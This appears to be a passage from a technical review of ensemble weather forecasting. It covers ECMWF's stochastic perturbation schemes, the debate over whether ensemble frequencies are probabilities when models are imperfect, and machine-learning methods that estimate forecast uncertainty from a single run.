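Leutbecher and colleagues measured the effect of the schemes by running 20-member ensembles from 46 dates between December 2014 and November 2015. One set perturbed only the starting states, and others also used SPPT, alone or with SKEB. For winds about 12 km up, SPPT increased the spread by more than 20 percent in the tropics and by less than 10 percent outside them. The CRPS improved by about 10 percent in the tropics but by at most 2 percent elsewhere. SKEB added little spread and improved skill negligibly.

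The error of the ensemble mean also fell by about 10 percent in the tropics. This suggests that SPPT does more than widen the ensemble, although more varied members produce a smoother average, which can lower the error by itself.

The same tests included an early version of SPP that perturbed 20 quantities. Outside the tropics, it added about 65 percent as much spread as SPPT. Its scores were generally somewhat worse than SPPT's, except for near-surface temperature in the first days. ECMWF then revised SPP for several years. Leutbecher and colleagues later compared the two schemes using eight-member forecasts from 282 dates on a 9 km grid. Outside the tropics, the revised SPP gave better forecasts overall than SPPT. In the tropics, some temperature forecasts improved by around 10 percent, but wind forecasts became 1 to 2 percent worse at some heights. Near the surface, SPP improved both temperature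 and wind forecasts and increased the wind spread two days ahead by about 25 percent.

### Several models or one corrected model

Forecasters can also combine ensembles from several weather centres to represent uncertainty about how to build a forecasting system, since the centres choose different equations, parametrizations and methods of analysis. Berner and colleagues point out that an ensemble in which each member keeps its own fixed parameter values is also a kind of multi-model ensemble, because each member has its own climate.

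If every member counts equally, the variance of the combined ensemble is

average variance within the models + variance between the models' means

with each model weighted by its number of members. Suppose two ensembles of equal size both have a spread of 2 degrees, but one has a mean of 11 and the other a mean of 15. The combined variance is 4 + 4 = 8, so the spread is 2.8 degrees. The extra spread appears only where the models disagree. If both are too cold for the same reason, the combined ensemble is too cold as well, a problem that also affects ensembles of climate models.

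Researchers can test combinations of models with TIGGE, an archive of global ensemble forecasts that began collecting data in October 2006. It holds forecasts from 13 centres (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026, *TIGGE at 20*). Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues used it to test whether several models were better than one good model with a statistical correction (2012, *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*).

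In the winter of 2008–09, a combination of nine ensembles, with 248 members in total, was no better than ECMWF's ensemble alone beyond the first two or three days of each forecast, perhaps because some of the other models were much weaker. A combination of only the four best ensembles, from Canada, the United States, the UK and ECMWF, had 117 members and beat ECMWF alone for temperature, both near the surface and about 1.5 km up.

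To correct the ECMWF forecast, Hagedorn and colleagues used ECMWF's reforecasts, which are new runs of the current model for past dates. ECMWF ran them once a week for the same calendar day in each of the previous 18 years. Five weeks of these runs gave 90 past cases from the same time of year. Hagedorn and colleagues fitted a regression to these cases and used it to adjust the mean and spread of each new ensemble forecast. The corrected forecasts were as good as the four-model combination and often better. The reforecasts added about 13 percent to the computation needed to run the ensemble.

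The main comparison used an ECMWF reanalysis as the truth, which could have favoured ECMWF. But the result also held against an American reanalysis and against observations from 250 European weather stations.

For near-surface temperature, combining the models helped mostly by increasing the spread, which then closely matched the error for the first six days. That spread was probably somewhat too large, because errors in the reanalysis add to the apparent forecast error. Correcting the ECMWF ensemble helped mainly by making its mean more accurate, and its spread remained too small. In the 70 percent example, combining the models corresponds to widening the interval and correcting the ensemble to removing the bias. For the large-scale pressure pattern, ECMWF's ensemble was already well calibrated, and neither method helped much.

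Hagedorn and colleagues could fully correct only ECMWF's forecasts, because no other model had suitable reforecasts. The others received at most a simple correction based on the previous 30 days, so a combination of several fully corrected models might have done better than ECMWF alone. The method also corrected each quantity separately, which makes it unsuitable for users who need joint probabilities. It needed the spread of ECMWF's members as well as their mean, so the result doesn't show that forecasters could do without an ensemble. Still, it shows that much of the benefit of several models can come from one model and a record of its errors.

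### Two recent changes at ECMWF

On 12 November 2024, ECMWF replaced SPPT with SPP in Cycle 49r1, a new version of its forecasting system. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that this brought the largest improvement in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011, several percent outside the tropics.

SPP accounts for only part of the improvement in forecasts, because the same upgrade included many other changes, which Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues list in *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*. The analysis began to use temperature readings from weather stations both day and night, and the land-surface model improved. ECMWF also refined the grid of its ensemble of data assimilations from 18 to 9 km. For near-surface wind in the northern winter, the upgrade improved the CRPS by 12 percent one day ahead and by 6 percent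 ten days ahead. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to the extra spread from SPP, a better method of calculating the wind 10 metres above the ground, and the land-surface changes.

Outside the tropics, the upgrade's finer grid and SPP together increased the spread of the data assimilations by 15 to 20 percent, and ECMWF reduced the singular-vector perturbations by 15 percent. This fits the suspicion that the singular vectors had been making up for uncertainty missing elsewhere.

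The results for tropical cyclones were mixed. The spread in their intensity had been too small and moved closer to the actual error, but ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted that the spread in their positions went from too small to too large. ECMWF attributes the greater spread and deeper cyclones to the finer grid of the data assimilations and to SPP.

SPP also produced too many extreme winds near the surface. ECMWF corrected this in Cycle 50r1, which issued its first real-time forecasts on 13 May 2026 (ECMWF, *Detailed model description*). Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025) explain in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* that the new version draws the perturbations to surface friction from a narrower range. The spread of near-surface wind fell by 15 percent, reversing much of the earlier increase. The upgrade also changed the analyses from which ECMWF's learned models start.

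In ECMWF's tests, the error of the ensemble mean for wind and rain fell by 1 to 2 percent, but the CRPS worsened by up to 3 percent. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, attribute part of this worsening to the ensemble's smaller spread.

The worse score doesn't necessarily mean worse forecasts, because the wind at a single station varies more than the grid-box average that the model predicts. Suppose the true uncertainty in the average is 2 metres per second, and the station typically differs from the average by 1.5. The station reading then has an uncertainty of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres per second. An ensemble with a spread of 2.5 would score better against the station than one with the correct spread of 2. When Polichtchouk and colleagues allowed for this effect, the deterioration almost disappeared for wind and halved for rain. They attribute the remaining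 deterioration for rain to other changes in the model, which now produces slightly too much light rain.

### Does the added noise go where it belongs?

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters usually increase the noise until the ensemble is no longer badly underdispersive. Critics object that the spread can then be right on average but still wrong on most days.

In the earlier example, half the days are calm, with a typical error of 1 degree, and half are stormy, with a typical error of 3. Suppose the starting error has a variance of 1 every day, and model error adds nothing on calm days and 8 on stormy ones. A forecaster who adds noise with a variance of 4 every day gets a total variance of 5, which equals the average squared error. But the spread is 2.24 degrees every day, so despite the extra computing, this ensemble would be no better at identifying risky days than a single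 forecast with its average past error.

Real schemes are better than that because their noise depends on the weather. When Leutbecher and colleagues mapped the perturbations for one day in December 2013, both SPPT and SPP put the most uncertainty in the middle atmosphere where there were thunderstorms. But SPPT also perturbed the clear night sky over much of the globe and left the air near the ground almost untouched. ECMWF's own researchers considered both features unrealistic. Yet SPPT had better average scores than SPP at the time, so a good average score is weak evidence that the uncertainty is in the right place.

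Before the Cycle 49r1 upgrade, ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread in the storm tracks, the regions where mid-latitude storms usually travel, and too little near the surface. Adding or removing the same amount of spread everywhere could not have corrected both errors. The upgrade reduced the excess in the storm tracks by only about 10 percent.

Another reason for suspicion is that noise with a large-scale pattern produces spread most efficiently, so forecasters are tempted to use it even where theory points to smaller scales. Leutbecher and colleagues admit this is a problem for SKEB, whose perturbations should be largest near the grid scale.

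Berner and colleagues reply that random perturbations do more than add spread. In ECMWF's seasonal forecasts, SPPT and SKEB reduced excessive thunderstorm activity around Indonesia. In an American climate model, sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific varied about three times too strongly over periods of two to four years, and SPPT markedly reduced the excess. Noise that only widened the range of outcomes would not have reduced this variation. These results are good evidence that noise can correct part of a model's behaviour, but they concern long-term averages and don't show that the spread is right on a particular day.

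The 2024 comparison of SPP with SPPT comes closer to answering the objection. Outside the tropics, SPP reduced the upper-air spread by 1 to 2 percent and still improved the scores, so the improvement can't have come from extra spread. SPP may have distributed the uncertainty better, or it may have helped only by removing excess spread. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare spread and error separately for different weather situations, as Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Flow-dependent reliability*.

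## The argument that ensemble frequencies are not probabilities when the model is wrong

Schemes such as SPP make random changes to a model in the hope of representing its errors. The statistician Leonard Smith, the philosopher Roman Frigg and their co-authors are much less hopeful. They accept that a forecaster with a perfect model can deal with an uncertain starting state by running an ensemble, whose frequencies are then as informative as the observations allow. But in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that forecasters have no comparable remedy when the model's equations are even slightly wrong. The share of ensemble members with rain would then be a fact about the model, and anyone who used it as the chance of rain could be badly misled.

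### Two almost identical models

Frigg and colleagues make their case with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. The forecaster's model predicts next week's value as

4r(1 − r)

while the fish actually follow

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴)

One week ahead, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005. But both are chaotic, and in the forecaster's model a small difference doubles every week on average. If r starts at 0.2, the true value a week later is 0.635 and the model predicts 0.640. After four weeks the true value is 0.79 and the prediction is 0.82. After eight weeks the true value is 0.93 and the prediction is 0.40.

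An ensemble doesn't solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 members through both formulas from the same narrow range of starting values and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The model gave almost no probability to the value that occurred and high probabilities to others.

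To check whether this was just bad luck, they repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points. They measured the mismatch at eight weeks with the relative entropy, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the model's probability for an interval and q is the true one. It is zero if the distributions are identical and could reach about 10.4 in this experiment. The model's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, so the distributions barely overlapped. A forecaster who has only the model can't tell whether its probabilities are close to the true ones in a given case.

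The climate researcher Erica Thompson named this sensitivity to a model's equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state.

### A casino that trusts its model

The model's probabilities for four weeks ahead look nearly right, but Frigg and colleagues argue that even small errors can be ruinous. They imagine a casino that takes bets on the fish population at that time. If the model gives an outcome a probability of p, a winning £1 bet pays £1/p, so an outcome the model puts at 1 percent pays £100. If the true chance of that outcome is 5 percent, each £1 bet on it returns £5 on average.

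Frigg and colleagues simulated nine gamblers who started with £1,000 each and knew nothing that the casino didn't. In every round, each gambler staked a tenth of their money on outcomes whose model probabilities fell within a fixed range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then simulated 2,048 casinos with £1 million each. Most went bust within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40.

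The experiment did not include a casino that took its odds from the true formula. With only 1,024 ensemble members, even that casino would sometimes have offered far too long odds on outcomes that few or no members predicted. Some of the losses may therefore come from the limited sample rather than the wrong model.

When the casino priced every outcome as if its probability were at least 5 percent, two gamblers still got rich. With a minimum of 20 percent, which limited the payout on a £1 bet to £5, it stopped losing money. If the model then gave an outcome a 95 percent chance, the casino would use 95 percent for that outcome and 20 percent for its opposite. These add up to 115 percent, so they aren't probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accept this, and think that someone who knows a model is wrong shouldn't derive ordinary probabilities from it.

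Frigg and colleagues object to the alternative of using many models and weighting each by its chance of being right. They argue that nobody can define the set of all possible models or justify one particular set of weights, and the models forecasters have may not include a correct one.

### Can a wrong model follow the real system?

Knowing the exact starting state wouldn't have helped the casino either, since the model goes from 0.2 to 0.40 in eight weeks, when the true value is 0.93. Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith reached a stronger conclusion in 2004, that an imperfect model may have no starting state from which it stays consistent with the observations. Frigg and colleagues use this result in their argument. If so, every forecast from the model eventually differs from the measurements by more than measurement error can explain, and an ensemble of any size would eventually have no member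 that follows the real weather.

A lot depends on how long "eventually" is. If the wrong fish model starts from 0.1981 instead of 0.2, it stays within 0.006 of the true values for all eight weeks. Someone whose fish counts were no more accurate than that would not notice the error. Nobody could have picked 0.1981 in advance, but an ensemble with a starting spread of 0.002 would include members close to it. The ensemble would be widely scattered by week eight, so its forecast would be vague but not badly misleading.

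The pond is therefore an extreme case, in which the starting state is known so precisely that nearly all the forecast error comes from the model. Leutbecher and Palmer estimate that much of the error in real weather forecasts comes from the starting state.

### Does the example carry over to real models?

Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability to generalise from the pond. A system is structurally stable if sufficiently small changes to its equations preserve the overall pattern of its trajectories, apart from a continuous relabelling of the states. Stability is typical of systems that move continuously in two dimensions, but in 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some more complicated systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume instability until they can show otherwise, but admit that they know of no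 rigorous proof that instability makes forecast probabilities diverge.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, consider most of these claims overstated. They object, among other things, that the comparison with the butterfly effect fails because there is no general measure of the distance between two sets of equations, as there is for two starting temperatures. The claim that "the slightest" error in a model ruins its forecasts therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure.

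In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but ask how often this happens. The mathematical results show that a small error in the equations can have large effects, but not whether it will or how quickly, so each model needs its own assessment. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, adds that Smale's theorem allows for whole classes of stable climate models. He also notes that the two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since both think structural errors can be serious in some cases.

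Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, but they claim only that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit how useful its probabilities can be for decisions. That is easier to defend than a warning about nonlinear models in general, but it does not establish which weather and climate models are structurally unstable.

Structural stability may also be the wrong property to look for. The two fish formulas have the same overall pattern of trajectories in the technical sense, but their eight-week forecasts disagree completely. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, gives the solar system as an opposite example. It is chaotic, but errors in the planets' positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can predict very precisely where the planets will be next century.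 Newton's law of gravity is also slightly wrong, but over a hundred years it misplaces Mercury by only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width.

Dethier suggests asking whether a conclusion would still hold under other assumptions that are plausible given the evidence. A thermometer reading of −5 degrees is better evidence of frost than a reading of −1, because it would still indicate frost if the thermometer were a few degrees out. This test suits forecasting better than an abstract theorem does, because the answer depends on how precise a forecast needs to be and how far ahead it extends.

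The critics are right that a one-variable model of a pond can't establish how most models behave, but their replies don't show that any particular ensemble's frequencies are trustworthy. Showing that requires evidence about that ensemble, and weather forecasters have far more such evidence than climate scientists do.

### Tomorrow's rain and the summer of 2080

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. If it has rained on 45 percent of the days for which an ensemble gave a 30 percent chance, the forecaster can issue 45 percent the next time the ensemble gives 30 percent. Likewise, if the casino's records showed that outcomes it gave a 1 percent chance happened 5 percent of the time, it could have protected itself by cutting the payout from £100 to £20, and its odds would still have come from ordinary probabilities. Frigg and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may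 be possible to separate good forecasts from bad ones in a system that keeps returning close to its earlier states.

Real ensembles also behave differently from the pond example, in which the model's probabilities became steadily worse over the first eight weeks. Wessel and colleagues found that the spread of ECMWF's ensemble is too small at first but comes fairly close to the error by day five. ECMWF has had decades of daily results to tune its ensemble with, so this is weak evidence about untested models, but it shows that an imperfect model can produce fairly good probabilities.

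Recalibration that treats calm and stormy days alike can still produce forecasts that are right on average but wrong for each kind of day. For the most extreme storms, there may be too few past cases to recalibrate the forecast at all.

Climate projections are much harder to check. Frigg and colleagues criticise UKCP09, a set of projections for the United Kingdom that gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. There will be only one summer of 2080, and people have to decide on flood defences and buildings long before then. Scientists can compare climate models with the past, but the past century was cooler than the one they want to predict.

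The argument might apply less to climate projections, because they describe long-run statistics and not the weather on a given day. In the pond example, the two distributions had spread out and looked alike again by weeks 16 and 32. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations needn't have similar long-run statistics, and that the real climate has no fixed long-run distribution because it is changing. They accept that people are warming the planet, which basic physics and observations support, but they object to precise probabilities for local details.

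### What agreement between climate models shows

Without a record of past successes, agreement among many models is strong evidence for a projection only if their errors are independent. But the climate scientist Reto Knutti and his colleagues showed in *Climate model genealogy* (2013) that most models closely resemble their own predecessors and that some share ideas and code with other models. A mistake in a widely used cloud formula can therefore affect several models with different names.

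Suppose 20 models each have a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, the average of the models has a typical error of 1/√20 = 0.22 degrees. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is

√(0.5 + 0.5/20) = 0.72 degrees

which is about as accurate as the average of two independent models. The shared errors also pull the models together and reduce their spread to about 0.71 degrees. Someone who saw only that spread and assumed independence would put the error of the average at 0.71/√20 = 0.16 degrees, less than a quarter of its real size.

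In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting a prediction because current models agree on it, and found that none justified much more confidence in the prediction. Agreement can still be informative when scientists understand the physical process behind a result and observations support it, because a shared coding error is then a less likely explanation. Lam draws on Knutti's later work to argue that confidence in projections should depend heavily on this kind of understanding.

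Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, want climate scientists to state how closely they think a model matches the real system. Such judgements are subjective, but a scientist who treats ensemble frequencies as probabilities has also made one, by assuming that the model is good enough.

The sceptics are therefore right that a raw frequency needs support from outside the model before anyone uses it as a probability. Thousands of past forecasts can provide that support for rain on Thursday, but for the hottest day of 2080 it has to come from physics, past climate and expert judgement, which may justify only a broad range. A learned ensemble also needs this support, because a model trained on past weather still differs from the real atmosphere, so the argument gives no reason to prefer members from a physics model.

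## The case for predicting uncertainty from a single forecast

If a record of past errors can correct an ensemble's probabilities, it might also supply probabilities without an ensemble. A forecaster would run the model once, and a neural network trained on thousands of earlier forecasts would estimate how wrong the new forecast is likely to be.

The argument is that some weather situations amplify errors more than others, and the forecast describes the situation, so the typical size of the error depends on the forecast. An ensemble estimates that size each day by running the model dozens of times, whereas a neural network could learn the relationship once from past forecasts and their errors. The predicted spread could then vary from day to day, unlike a fixed spread based on the average past error.

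Whether a network can predict a forecast's uncertainty from that forecast alone depends on how complicated the relationship is and how many past cases it can learn from. If, for example, deep lows tend to produce large errors wherever they occur, the network doesn't need past days that closely match today's whole atmosphere, which Leutbecher and Palmer expected to be too rare.

### Learning from spread or from errors

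One way to train such a network is to give it single forecasts from past dates and have it reproduce the spread of the matching ensembles. This requires an ensemble for every training date, and the network also learns the ensemble's faults. If the ensemble has a spread of 2 degrees when the typical error is 3, a network that reproduces the spread perfectly will predict 2.

The alternative is to train on the errors that actually occurred. These include the effects of model error, but each past forecast provides only one error for each place and time, and a very uncertain forecast can turn out almost right by luck. The network has to find the pattern across many similar cases. A common way to do this is to minimise a loss derived from the likelihood of a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution. For one quantity with error e and predicted variance σ², the loss is

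ln σ² + e²/σ²

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises an error that is large compared with the predicted spread. Suppose two past forecasts were almost identical, but one had an error of 1 degree and the other an error of 3, so the average squared error was 5. The average loss is lowest, at 2.61, when the predicted spread is √5 = 2.24 degrees. It rises to 2.75 for a spread of 3 degrees and to 5 for a spread of 1 degree, so overconfidence is penalised more than excessive caution.

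Sacco and colleagues, who used this loss, assumed that the errors left after a first network has corrected the forecast follow a bell curve centred on zero. They also assumed that errors at different places and times are independent, and they ignored errors in the analysis. The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the bell curve assumption matters mainly when a forecaster turns the spread into probabilities. A bell curve describes rainfall poorly, for example, because rainfall is often exactly zero and occasionally very heavy.

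### From a confidence rating to a full forecast

In *Predicting weather forecast uncertainty with machine learning*, Scher and Messori (2018) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images and maps, on past forecasts. Given the state of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast, the network produced a single number for how predictable the weather was compared with what is usual for the time of year. It predicted uncertainty less well than an ensemble but better than several other methods that don't run a weather model. The main limit seemed to be the number of past forecasts available for training.

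*Predicting Weather Uncertainty with Deep Convnets* (2019) estimated the spread of an ensemble from a small set of runs. Grönquist, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, then tested both kinds of training on ECMWF reforecasts for 1999 to 2017. They first trained a network to predict the spread of ten members from five, for two-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up. Its estimates were 16 percent closer to the ten-member spread than the five members' own spread was.

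They then trained the network on actual errors instead and added a second network to correct the mean. This lowered CRPS by 14.5 percent compared with the five raw members and by 11 percent compared with all ten. A standard statistical correction of the same five members lowered CRPS by only 5.5 percent, so the networks did more than remove simple biases. But the method still needed five runs, so it is better evidence for using smaller ensembles than for using a single forecast.

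### A test with and without model error

Sacco and colleagues gave their networks only one forecast. They used the eight-variable Lorenz-96 system, first with a perfect model and then with one that replaced the fast variables with a straight-line formula. To produce the analyses, they combined simulated observations with short forecasts from a 50-member ensemble. They then ran the same 50 members further ahead as the benchmark, and started the single forecast from the members' mean. The networks were trained on 7,000 cases and tested on another 3,000.

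The forecasts extended 4, 80 and 160 time steps ahead, or very roughly six hours, five days and ten days of real weather. One network corrected the forecast, and another estimated the variance of the remaining error. At the two longer lead times, both networks received the forecast for the start, the halfway point and the target time. In trials of different inputs, earlier stages of the forecast helped more than stages after the target time, perhaps because model error builds up as the forecast runs.

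Sacco and colleagues trained the variance network in three ways. The first version learned the ensemble's variance. The other two learned from actual errors, one by minimising (σ² − e²)², the squared difference between the predicted variance and the squared error, and the other by minimising the Gaussian likelihood loss.

With the perfect model, the ensemble's spread was more strongly correlated with the size of the forecast error than the networks' estimates were at all three lead times. Sacco and colleagues expected this, because the members of a perfect-model ensemble are close to a direct sample of the possible outcomes. The networks' estimates rose and fell in similar places to the spread but varied less. At ten days, the corrected forecast had a smaller error than the original single forecast, so the network had learned to smooth away some unpredictable detail. The ensemble mean had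 a smaller error than either.

The ensemble's 90 percent intervals were too narrow five and ten days ahead, possibly because its starting states understated the error in the analysis. The network trained on the ensemble's spread had the same fault.

With the imperfect model, however, the corrected forecasts had smaller errors than the ensemble mean at every lead time. At five and ten days, the networks' intervals also had better coverage than the ensemble's, and their spread followed the errors about as well as the ensemble's did. The ensemble had the worst coverage of all the methods, including a single forecast with a constant spread.

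Sacco and colleagues also checked calibration with a version of the rank histogram for continuous distributions, using a measure of unevenness that is 0 for a flat histogram. At five days, the ensemble's histogram was U-shaped and scored 0.80, while the network trained with the Gaussian likelihood scored 0.09.

This is good evidence that a network can learn the effects of model error from past cases, but much weaker evidence that a network would beat a real ensemble, because the ensemble in this test did not represent model error. All 50 members used the same faulty equations, without the random perturbations that ECMWF has applied since 1998. The networks also had 7,000 past cases to learn from, and nobody used those cases to correct the ensemble.

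Much of the networks' advantage probably came from correcting the forecast rather than estimating its spread. The network trained on the ensemble's variance had better coverage than the ensemble, which Sacco and colleagues attribute partly to the network's more accurate central forecast. But the correction also left fewer extreme values in the forecasts.

### Why the networks were overconfident at six hours

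At six hours, the shortest lead time, the networks trained on actual errors did badly with both models, because the forecast and the analysis used to check it share some error. This is why their 90 percent intervals had only the 63 percent coverage already mentioned with the perfect model.

For example, suppose the forecast has a typical error of 1.1 degrees, the analysis has a typical error of 1 degree, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.85. The typical difference between forecast and analysis is

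√(1.1² + 1² − 2 × 0.85 × 1.1 × 1) = 0.58 degrees

A network that learns from this difference will predict a spread about half as large as it should be, so its 90 percent intervals will contain the truth about 62 percent of the time. The problem nearly disappears for forecasts several days ahead, because the forecast error is then much larger than the analysis error and nearly independent of it. For example, if the forecast error is 5 degrees and uncorrelated with the analysis error, the typical difference is 5.1 degrees.

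The network trained on the ensemble's spread avoided this problem because it never learned the variance from the difference between forecast and analysis. At very short range, an ensemble's spread can therefore be a better training target than observable forecast errors.

### Pressure over the South Atlantic

Sacco and colleagues also tried the method on real 72-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the South Atlantic. They used NCEP reforecasts for 2000 to 2019, about 5,100 for training and 1,100 for testing. As in the Lorenz-96 tests, the networks received a single forecast and trained on the analyses.

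The networks again had a smaller error and better coverage than the ensemble. The unevenness score of their histograms was 0.15, against 1.03 for the ensemble. But the ensemble's spread correlated more strongly with the actual errors, so it still distinguished risky forecasts from safe ones better. In a forecast of an intense storm in June 2019, both methods put the greatest uncertainty at the storm's centre and to its east, though the network's map was smoother.

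The comparison of coverage is unfair to this ensemble because it had only five members. If the truth and five members are independent draws from the same bell curve, a 90 percent interval calculated from the members' mean and standard deviation contains the truth only 79 percent of the time, so even a perfect five-member ensemble would have looked overconfident. A spread estimated from five members is also very noisy, which makes the ensemble's better correlation with the errors more impressive. A larger ensemble would probably have had a bigger lead in correlation.

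### Adding uncertainty to a learned forecast

The single forecast can also come from a learned model. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (Bülte, Horat and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of adding uncertainty to forecasts for Europe from Pangu-Weather, a model trained on ERA5 that produces one forecast at a time. The study used 2018 to 2021 for training and 2022 for testing, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble as the benchmark.

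One method, EasyUQ by Eva-Maria Walz and colleagues, assumes only that a higher forecast should never make high outcomes less likely. Suppose the model forecast 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees on four past days, and the actual temperatures were 11, 15, 13 and 17. To find the chance of 14 degrees or less, EasyUQ marks each day 1 if the temperature was that low and 0 if it wasn't, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The chance should not rise as the forecast gets warmer, but it does between the second and third days, so EasyUQ averages those two values. The probabilities become 100, 50, 50 and 0 percent. Repeating this for every threshold gives a complete distribution for each forecast value.

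The method doesn't assume a bell curve and has no settings to tune. But the distribution it predicts at each place depends only on the forecast value there. Two days with a forecast of 12 degrees get the same distribution, even if one is calm and the other stormy.

The other method, a regression network, predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve. It is trained to minimise the CRPS directly and can use Pangu-Weather's forecasts of several quantities at the same place. The table gives the average CRPS (lower is better) of both methods and the ensemble for temperature 2 metres above the ground, in degrees, and for west–east wind at 10 metres, in metres per second.

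| Quantity | Lead time | ECMWF ensemble | EasyUQ | Regression network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6 to 48 hours | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Temperature | 48 to 120 hours | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Temperature | Beyond 120 hours | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Wind | 6 to 48 hours | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 48 to 120 hours | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Wind | Beyond 120 hours | 1.54 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

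For temperature, a single learned forecast with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty beat a 50-member physics-based ensemble for about the first five days of the forecast. For wind, the advantage was small and lasted only about two days. Beyond five days, the ensemble was better for all five quantities in the study, and for the large-scale pressure pattern the single-forecast methods scored 12 to 15 percent worse. But the single-forecast methods were generally the best calibrated, and the ensemble had slightly too little spread.

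The short-range result for temperature probably overstates the case for using a single forecast. Bülte and colleagues judged the forecasts against ERA5, which Pangu-Weather was trained on and started from. ECMWF's ensemble started from different analyses and represents mountains differently. Both statistical methods also removed local biases. The ensemble would have been much harder to beat with a similar correction, but it received none because the archive of past forecasts was too slow to download.

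The quality of the single forecast also matters a great deal. With FourCastNet, a less accurate learned model, the same methods beat the ensemble only for near-surface temperature in roughly the first two days.

Bülte and colleagues also ran Pangu-Weather 50 times, perturbing the starting state each time with scaled differences between past weather maps. Beyond five days, these runs scored better than both single-forecast methods for every quantity, even without bias correction. Since the model was the same, the improvement must have come from the additional runs. This supports the claim that forecasters need an ensemble at longer range, but counts against the claim that a physics model has to produce the members. Two other ways of perturbing the starting state did much worse, so extra runs don't automatically help.

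### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work confirms that a single forecast can support good probabilities for one quantity at one place. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) applied EasyUQ to ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast worldwide throughout 2020. For pressure, temperature and wind, the CRPS was very close to that of ECMWF's full ensemble. It tended to be slightly better at one day ahead and was worse at seven and ten days.

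Gneiting and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to the same cases on which they scored it, so this wasn't a real forecasting test. They wanted to measure how much information a single forecast contains, to compare physics-based and learned models fairly. Fitting in hindsight improves EasyUQ's score and ensures that it can't be worse than the climate average's, which no real forecaster can guarantee. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that this advantage roughly offsets the extra information in the ensemble, which becomes more important at longer lead times. The pattern agrees with that of Bülte and colleagues, who tested their methods on a separate year. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, have since extended the measure to extremes, also with hindsight.

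EasyUQ is slightly less well calibrated than its reputation suggests. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) fitted it to three-day wind forecasts from a learned model and tested it on a different year. The observations fell too often at points where the forecast probability was a simple fraction, such as 1/2 or 1/3, because EasyUQ averages groups of past cases, as in the four-day example, where two days gave a probability of 50 percent. Earlier studies probably missed the problem because they used histograms with only 10 to 20 bars. Smoothing the distributions removed the spikes at these fractions but introduced other calibration errors. It barely changed the CRPS, from 0.4397 to 0.4395, so the flaw seems to matter little in practice.

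Conformal prediction, another popular method, sets the width of an interval from the errors of past forecasts. It guarantees the right coverage on average if future cases resemble past ones. But *Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) points out that when the method uses only the absolute errors of single predictions, the intervals have nearly the same width in every case. Such intervals do little to identify the risky days, when a forecast is especially uncertain.

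Intervals with 90 percent coverage at every location might miss the actual temperature across a tenth of the map each day, or across the whole map one day in ten. The difference would matter a lot to a national electricity company. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) examined this problem by comparing eight methods on temperature forecasts from a simple network and from ECMWF's high-resolution model, at lead times from six hours to ten days. Adjusting the intervals each day according to the season and recent errors made the misses less clustered, but it improved the overall interval score by at most 0.6 percent. Season and recent errors are crude guides to today's weather, though, and a network that uses the full forecast might do better.

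*TyphoonWorld* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting satellite images of typhoons, including a learned ensemble and a network that directly predicts a mean and variance. Across forecasts, the spread from each had a correlation of 0.78 with the average error. Within individual images, the network located the errors better, with a correlation of 0.33 against 0.25 for the ensemble. But the task may be unusually favourable to the network, because a simple measure of contrast in the last observed image already had a correlation of 0.75 with the error. Extra runs add less information when so much of the difficulty is visible at the start.

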